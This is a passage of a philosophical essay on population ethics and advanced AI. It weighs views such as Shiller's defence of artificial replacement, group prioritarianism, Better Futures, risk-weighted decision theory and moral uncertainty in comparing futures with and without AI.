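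He then considers a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, which says that replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries makes the world better. If we start with 100 humans and apply the principle 100 times, we get 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. Each step is an improvement according to the principle, so the final world is the best.

On many views, every step is acceptable. Total welfare and welfare per unit of resources both rise a thousandfold, and average welfare rises too. Prioritarians favour the worse off, but this does little to change the result. If we count the square root of each individual's welfare, a human with 100 contributes 10, while ten minds with 10,000 each contribute 1,000. Even if we ignored all welfare above the best human level, ten minds at that level would count for more than one human. Every step is also acceptable on critical-level views, as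 long as the new minds are well above the critical level.

Hong says that every existing welfarist axiology, meaning one on which only welfare makes outcomes better or worse, recommends giving everything to the AIs. But his own discussion includes an exception, the strong person-affecting view that an outcome can't be better unless it is better for someone. On that view, replacing a human with ten new minds isn't an improvement, because it benefits nobody who would otherwise have existed. Hong is dissatisfied with this view because it makes so many populations incomparable and doesn't rank a world of only super-beneficiaries below one they share with humans.

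The claim also depends on the new minds being individually better off than humans. The digital minds in the replacement future are numerous but not blissful, so the average view ranks the no-AI future higher. On some standard views, humanity's claim to resources is therefore safer if digital minds need few resources and are only moderately happy.

### A share for each group

Hong proposes a theory that counts the welfare of groups. In his example, we must choose between a nature reserve and a shopping mall. The reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare a year each. The mall would destroy their habitat but give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would choose the reserve. Hong suggests this is because the bears are a badly off group and would otherwise be wiped out.

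According to group prioritarianism, we should first add up the welfare of each group. We then apply a function *g* that rises more and more slowly, and add the results:

value = *g*(welfare of AIs) + *g*(welfare of humans)

If *g* is the square root, the AIs turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, and humans get *x* percent of the resources, the value is

√(1,000 × (100 − *x*)) + √*x*

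This is highest when the AIs have 1,000 times as much as the humans, so humanity's best share is about 0.1 percent. If the AIs are 10,000 times as efficient, humanity's best share is about 0.01 percent. If *g* is a logarithm instead, the best split is 50–50 however efficient the AIs are. This is because multiplying a group's welfare by a constant then adds the same amount to the value of every split.

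The theory rules out giving everything to the AIs, but it doesn't specify which function to use, and that choice can change humanity's share from a thousandth to a half. A thousandth may be plenty if the resources include other galaxies, but if all the resources would support only 8 billion people, a thousandth of them would support 8 million.

It is also hard to define a group. The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if everyone is a group of one, and it no longer protects humanity if humans and AIs form a single group. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in welfare. He thinks humans and super-beneficiaries clearly qualify, but leaves a full account for later work.

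Splitting groups creates another problem. Suppose a group has 1,000 units of welfare, and slightly oppressing its bald members turns them into a separate group. The original group's score is the square root of 1,000, or about 32, but two groups with nearly 500 units each have a combined score of about 45. To avoid calling this an improvement, Hong says that populations containing different groups are incomparable. He admits this also implies that creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse.

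This also limits what group prioritarianism implies about AI. It ranks a future that humans share with AIs above one where AIs have replaced them, but it treats a future with only humans as incomparable with both. It therefore gives us a reason not to let humanity die out once the AIs exist, but no reason to avoid creating them.

### Shiller's defence of replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings who would live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently. He assumes that engineers will be able to give these beings every morally relevant feature of natural minds, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human faults such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and bodies that decay with age.

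Shiller's main principle is that we should greatly improve the welfare of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. Most people already accept that we shouldn't make future generations much worse off for a small gain of our own. He argues that it's hard to accept one principle without the other. Our choices determine who will be born, so we are usually choosing between a better-off population and a different, worse-off one. He thinks any reason not to choose the worse-off population is therefore also a reason to choose the better-off one.

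He doesn't want anyone to be killed or forced to stop having children. Humanity would gradually shrink as people chose to create artificial offspring instead of biological children, and the last humans would have those offspring for company. He leaves open whether this would be a duty, and says only that it would be the good and decent thing to do.

The replacement future in the running example fails Shiller's conditions. Existing people lose seven-eighths of their remaining welfare, which isn't a small loss, and the digital minds have much worse lives than the humans who would otherwise have been born. Someone could therefore agree with Shiller and still oppose this future. A future that fitted his proposal would leave existing people with their 40 good life-years and fill the world with minds that had, say, 200 each.

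Shiller answers several objections. If struggle and imperfection make lives better, engineers could give artificial beings the right amount of both, and it would be surprising if humans already had it. Even if medicine could perfect humans instead, they would still need food and space. If we value diversity, artificial minds could differ from one another far more than people do, and we could keep a small number of humans. Hong offers a square-root formula in humanity's defence, but it could lead to much the same division of resources.

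Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019) argues that Shiller overlooks how people have been making their lives better and more artificial ever since they invented language and writing. This history blurs the line between natural and artificial beings, but it doesn't show whether we should stop having children. Sauchelli raises a related point about who counts as "us". If some AIs could be members of humanity, humanity might not be extinct in a future where only AIs survived.

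A better objection is that human extinction may be a large loss for existing people. Many of them want children and grandchildren, and care about human life continuing. Shiller's principle doesn't require large sacrifices, so it supports extinction only if the prospect comes to bother people much less than it bothers most of them now. Shiller thinks attachment to humanity's survival resembles bias in favour of one's own race or sex. Even if he is right, frustrating it could make people's lives worse.

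There are also reasons to create artificial beings without replacing anyone. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* responds to a proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça to prepare AI successors in case a disaster wipes out humanity. It suggests that the effort might be better spent on preventing such a disaster, but accepts that a backup could be worth having if the successors were conscious.

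### Outcomes, permission and partiality

Replacing humans might be wrong even if the outcome would be good. Killing 8 billion people to make room for happier minds would violate those people's rights, however much it raised total welfare. Hong assumes for the sake of argument that only consequences determine how we should act, but he thinks there may well be other reasons not to replace humanity. He wants to persuade people who care only about welfare because he fears they might otherwise help replace us.

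If everyone freely decided to have no children, many people would think that nobody had acted wrongly, even if the outcome was worse. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick disagreed and called a universal refusal to have children the greatest conceivable crime. But he was thinking of a world where nothing replaced humans, and his objection would be much weaker if happy artificial beings came next.

Whether humans may favour their own kind is a further question. Parents may spend money on their own child even when it would do more good for a stranger's child, without thinking that the stranger's child matters less. Similarly, someone could agree that a future full of happy AIs would be better and still claim a right to keep some resources for humans. This kind of partiality permits people not to aim for the best future, but doesn't change how futures rank.

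Barnett accepts partiality towards living people but objects to partiality towards humanity as an abstract category. He compares the latter to a nationalist caring more about the survival of the nation than about the people in it. He asks us to choose between two futures. In the first, everyone lives for another 100 years in utopia, then all humans die painlessly and conscious aliens inherit the world. In the second, everyone lives through two hellish years and dies painfully, then new humans take over. He expects most people to choose the first.

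They probably would, but the example only shows that a large enough difference to living people can outweigh the survival of the species. If living people's lives would go equally well in either case, many would probably prefer human successors to equally happy aliens. They could have this preference and still reject the trade that Barnett finds unreasonable, which is to delay a cure for ageing by a century to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point.

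Partiality toward humans also justifies less once digital minds exist. It may permit us not to create a thousand trillion rivals for land and energy, but it would be a much weaker defense for switching those minds off or making them suffer for our convenience, just as a parent's love for her own child doesn't entitle her to harm someone else's.

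## Judging when the facts and the theory are both uncertain

Nobody can directly choose a row of the example's table. If a government lets companies build advanced AI, there is some chance of the shared future and some chance of the others. If it bans advanced AI, the no-AI future could last anywhere from a few more decades to many thousands of years. Philosophers use the word "prospect" for a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability.

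The usual way to rank prospects is by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. Suppose AI had a 50 percent chance of leading to the shared future, 20 percent to the replacement future, 10 percent to the mixed one and 20 percent to the empty one. This prospect would be worth about 7,500 trillion good life-years on the total view, and about 700 good life-years to each existing person.

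### Surviving and flourishing

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, splits the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future, meaning one that goes better than 99.99 percent of the ways things could go. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell 2025) multiplies the two to approximate the value of the future.

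In MacAskill's illustration, the chance of survival is above 80 percent, and the value of the future given survival is below 10 percent of that of the best feasible future. He says these figures are close to his own views. At exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing every threat to survival would add 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent. Raising the value given survival from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every threat.

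He uses these figures to compare two kinds of work, and doesn't compare the prospect with a future without AI. If the figures describe a future with advanced AI, that prospect is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent, of the best feasible future, and a no-AI prospect is better only if it is worth more than that. If humanity had a 90 percent chance of surviving without AI, the futures in which it survived would have to average nearly 9 percent of the best feasible future to match that.

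On the total view, a civilisation that stayed on Earth could hardly reach that level. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. The no-AI future could compete if people settled other galaxies without AI, or if futures with AI contained so much misery that their expected value was near zero or negative.

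Other views give less weight to size. On the average view, if the best feasible future had an average welfare of 200, the no-AI future, with an average of 69.8, would be worth 35 percent as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider views on which value has an upper limit. In one of their illustrations, a hundred billion free and happy people in our solar system achieve 80 percent of the possible value on such a view, and a good no-AI future might come close to that. But the 8 percent figure doesn't carry over to other views, because the value of the AI prospect changes too. If AI could give existing people 1,400 good life-years, the no-AI future again looks poor for them, since the 40 it offers are less than 3 percent of that.

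The split also counts an AI takeover as a near-total loss, although on the total view the replacement future keeps about 98 percent of the shared future's value. If half of the 20 percent chance of not surviving came from takeovers that were on average as good as the surviving futures, the AI prospect would be worth 9 percent instead of 8.

### Why most futures might fall short

People in the past often failed to see that the slavery and cruel punishments around them were wrong, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that even a rich and free society could make mistakes as serious. People may wrong a huge number of digital minds by owning them, but if they give digital minds the vote, those minds will soon outnumber humans and control most of what society does, and whatever is distinctively valuable about human values could be lost. Theories of welfare will also diverge more than they do now.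 Better health is good for almost anyone, whether welfare is pleasure or getting what one wants, but engineers who could design minds from scratch would have to choose which of the two to aim for.

They add a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. The best feasible future in this model has a value of about 0.48, so an average future is worth 6 to 7 percent as much.

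People might still reach a small target if they aimed at it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will aim at it. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that few people want to act on them, and if there aren't, people who reflect carefully have little reason to agree. Great wealth may not make people much more altruistic either, since billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what their fortunes could earn in a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargains between people with different values. After considering these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's value, given survival, from under 1 percent to between 5 and 10 percent.

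The five-factor model treats the factors as independent and multiplies them, and both choices are open to criticism. The factors are unlikely to be independent, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too. If they were perfectly correlated, the average future would be worth 17 percent of the best feasible one. Multiplying affects the result even more, since averaging independent factors would give 58 percent. Some goods do seem to multiply, as when severe depression spoils an otherwise fortunate life, but it's much less clear that a galaxy of happy people loses nearly all its value because they are too alike.

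The scale is also hard to accept. A future is 10 percent as good as the best one if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view has the unintuitive implication that we should hope for a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction over a guarantee of any of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that hoping for such a gamble doesn't mean it would be right to take it. Still, anyone who wouldn't even hope for it has a reason to think those futures are worth more than MacAskill and Moorhouse say.

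### Caution about the long run

Someone who ranks prospects by expected value gives no weight to risk as such, so they are indifferent between 5,000 trillion good life-years for certain and an even chance of 10,000 trillion or nothing. Mogensen explains that standard decision theory doesn't require this indifference. Under the theory, people should maximise expected utility, but utility is measured by their preferences among gambles, so the theory can't show that utility has to rise in proportion to total welfare. Once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, natural extensions of the theory even require utility to have a limit, although total welfare has none.

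The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) is just *p*, this is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², an even chance of doing better counts for only a quarter.

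Suppose the choice is between a certain no-AI future and a gamble between the shared future and the empty one. By expected total welfare, the gamble is better if the chance of the shared future is above 0.7 percent. With *p*², the chance has to be above 8.3 percent. Buchak thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. A function of the same kind with that weighting requires a chance of about 15 percent. Caution therefore makes a large difference to the odds people should accept, although a real no-AI future would also be a gamble.

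Buchak argues that we should be very cautious in decisions that mainly affect future people, because we don't know their attitudes to risk and shouldn't expose them to risks they could reasonably reject. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew concludes from a version of this principle that people who care only about how good outcomes are should prefer human extinction. If survival could lead only to a very good future or an equally bad one, someone maximising expected value would choose survival whenever the good future was more likely. Someone with the most cautious of the attitudes above would choose it only if the good future had a chance of more than about 76 percent.

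Mogensen objects that Buchak's reason for caution applies to each person's prospects, not to total welfare. In his example, a lottery decides the welfare of two cautious people. One option gives them a slightly higher total whatever the outcome, but both prefer the other. If we respect their attitudes to risk, we should choose the option they prefer, even though the total is certain to be lower. This is a good reply to Pettigrew, whose conclusion depends on caution about the total. The reply leaves open how to be cautious on behalf of people who may never exist, and Mogensen thinks that adding up each person's own cautious assessment works badly for such people.

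### Ten percent confidence in the total view

Many people are unsure which population axiology is right. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) prefer to treat this uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. We multiply an option's value on each theory by our credence in that theory (how likely we think it is to be true) and add up the results. They object to acting only on the theory we find most plausible, because it might still have only a 10 percent chance of being true. We could then choose an option that we were 90 percent sure was much worse than another.

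"Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology", by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, shows that if we weight the value each theory assigns to an option by how likely we think the theory is to be true, the total view and critical-level views increasingly determine our choice as populations grow, even if we think those views are probably false. On the total view, the amount at stake grows without limit as more people are affected, while on a narrow person-affecting view it is limited by the number of people who already exist.

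Suppose someone has 10 percent credence in the total view and 90 percent in the narrow view, and must choose between the no-AI and replacement futures. On the total view, the replacement future is better by about 9,930 trillion good life-years. On the narrow view, the no-AI future is better by 35 good life-years for each of 8 billion people, or 0.28 trillion in total. Weighted by her credences, these differences come to 993 trillion in favour of replacement and 0.25 trillion against. She should therefore prefer the early death of everyone alive, although she is 90 percent sure that this is the worse outcome. The verdict would be the same if her credence in the total view were one in 30,000.

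Greaves and Ord give a less extreme example. Suppose the present generation could give up 0.1 percent of its welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity could otherwise expect to last a million years, with 7 billion people born each century, the sacrifice is worth making for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of her credence in person-affecting views.

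A critical-level view can outweigh the total view. Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence between several critical levels has the same effect as putting it all on their credence-weighted average, with the total view counting as a critical level of zero. In the running example, the replacement future is better than the no-AI future if the critical level is below 9.9. So if someone divides that 10 percent between the total view and a critical level of 15, the no-AI future comes out better when about two-thirds or more goes to the critical level of 15.

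### Comparing the stakes

These calculations assume that a good life-year for an existing person is worth the same on both views. Neither view implies this, though it is a natural assumption because the two views seem to agree about what is good for people and disagree only about which people count. We could multiply every value on the narrow view by a million without changing how it ranks anything, and the calculations would then favor the no-AI future.

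Another approach is to give theories equal influence by rescaling their values so that the same amount is at stake on each. We could set the gap between the best and worst options to 1 on every theory, or equalise the variance, which measures how widely the values are spread. The table applies these methods to the same credences of 10 and 90 percent.

| How the stakes are compared | Weight for replacement (total view) | Weight for no-AI (narrow view) | Better future |
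|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for an existing person's good life-year, in trillions | 993 | 0.25 | Replacement |
| Equal gap between best and worst of all five futures | 0.097 | 0.023 | Replacement |
| Equal variance across all five futures | 0.22 | 0.057 | Replacement |
| Equal gap between best and worst of no-AI, replacement and empty | 0.099 | 0.90 | No-AI |

The last row differs because the shared future isn't available. When it is, the narrow view's scale runs from 5 good life-years to 1,400, so a loss of 35 looks small. Without the shared future, the same loss spans the whole scale. It seems wrong that the choice between two futures should depend on whether a third is available. We could avoid this by fixing the scale across all possible options, but Greaves and Ord note that those are hard to define exactly.

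MacAskill and Moorhouse point to a related problem with giving every theory the same gap between extinction and the best feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than previously thought. Under this method, anyone who learned this should have cut the weight they gave to theories like the total view by a factor of more than a billion. It is hard to see why discovering more galaxies should reduce the weight of those theories.

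### Parliaments and thresholds

Bostrom and Ord suggested a method that doesn't need a common unit. We imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The delegates for the narrow view would have 90 percent of the seats, so they could insist on the no-AI future. But they don't mind what happens after everyone now alive has died, so they could let the others create a thousand trillion digital minds then. Existing people would keep their 40 good life-years, and the total would be slightly higher than in the replacement future.

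This is an attractive compromise, but maximising expected value would also choose it if it were available. The methods disagree when no such compromise is available. The parliament then protects existing people, but it also lets a small majority overrule theories under which far more is at stake. Its results could also depend on the rules for who sets the agenda and what happens if talks fail.

We could also ignore any theory in which our credence is very low. Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny credence in the view that setting cats on fire for fun is good shouldn't control what we do, however much would be at stake if that view were true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss this problem, which they call fanaticism, in *Moral Uncertainty*. But Greaves and Ord think an honest enquirer should give the total and critical-level views a credence of at least about 1 percent. They compare acting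 on such views to insuring a house that will probably never burn down.

A threshold high enough to exclude a theory with a credence of 10 percent would exclude most theories that philosophers take seriously. The result would also depend on how we count theories. If we split the total view into twenty versions, each with a different account of welfare, a credence of 10 percent in the total view becomes half a percent in each version. Greaves and Ord accept that some people will see their results as a reason to reject the method. That reaction seems fair in the replacement case, where the method recommends sacrificing everyone alive for a theory that the person choosing thinks is almost certainly false.

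### When nobody knows the consequences

All these methods require probabilities for outcomes, and we often have no idea what those probabilities should be. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Hitler. Lenman argued that because almost any act can change who is born, the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of all the consequences, and it's hard to see how they could guide us.

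Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these effects aren't a problem. If we have no more reason to think that sparing the woman will lead to a tyrant than that killing her will, the possibilities cancel out in advance. She thought we face a harder problem when we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions but can't tell how to weigh them. Slowing AI down is such a case. It could give researchers time to make AI safe, or it could hand the lead to a more reckless developer, and these possibilities aren't symmetrical, so they don't cancel out.

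Someone in this position may have to work with a range of probabilities. In the earlier gamble between the shared and empty futures, with the no-AI future as the safe alternative, expected value favours gambling if the chance of success is above 0.7 percent on the total view, and above 2.5 percent for existing people. If she can say only that the chance is between 0.1 and 50 percent, she should suspend judgement about which option is better. If she can narrow the range to between 5 and 50 percent, she is still very ignorant of the odds, but the gamble has the higher expected value on both views at every probability in that range.

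We may also have left out outcomes that nobody has thought of. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson wrote a book in 2021 about how to reason when we suspect that our list of possibilities is incomplete. We can add "something else" to the list and give it a probability, but it's hard to say how good or bad it would be. If AI had a 20 percent chance of leading to something unimagined, worth anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000 trillion good life-years, the value of the prospect could shift by up to 2,000 trillion in either direction, or 28 times the value of the whole no-AI future. A no-AI future could surprise us too, but probably not on that scale, so we can't assume that the surprises cancel out.

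### Keeping options open

Suspending judgement about which future is better doesn't settle what to do, because doing nothing is also a choice. The same ignorance is a good reason to keep both futures possible if we can expect to learn something that would change our decision, if whoever is in charge would act on it, and if waiting would do less harm than a mistake. If nothing we could learn would help, waiting does harm without improving the decision.

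MacAskill thinks we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He wants society to aim for "viatopia", a state from which it could find its way to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In such a state, the risk of catastrophe would probably be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful thought.

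Whether waiting helps depends partly on the question. More research may well show whether a particular design is safe, and perhaps whether digital minds can suffer. It's less clear that more reflection would bring people closer to agreement about population ethics. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start at the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Later generations could therefore know more than we do and still disagree about ethics as much as we do.

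An AI takeover could close off nearly every option humans have. A permanent ban on advanced AI could close off options too, because a state powerful enough to enforce it might also stop anyone from arguing against it, and a war or an engineered virus could kill everyone while it was in force. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. A ban that expired after ten years unless governments renewed it would keep more options open than a permanent one, as long as governments could enforce it and were willing to let it lapse.
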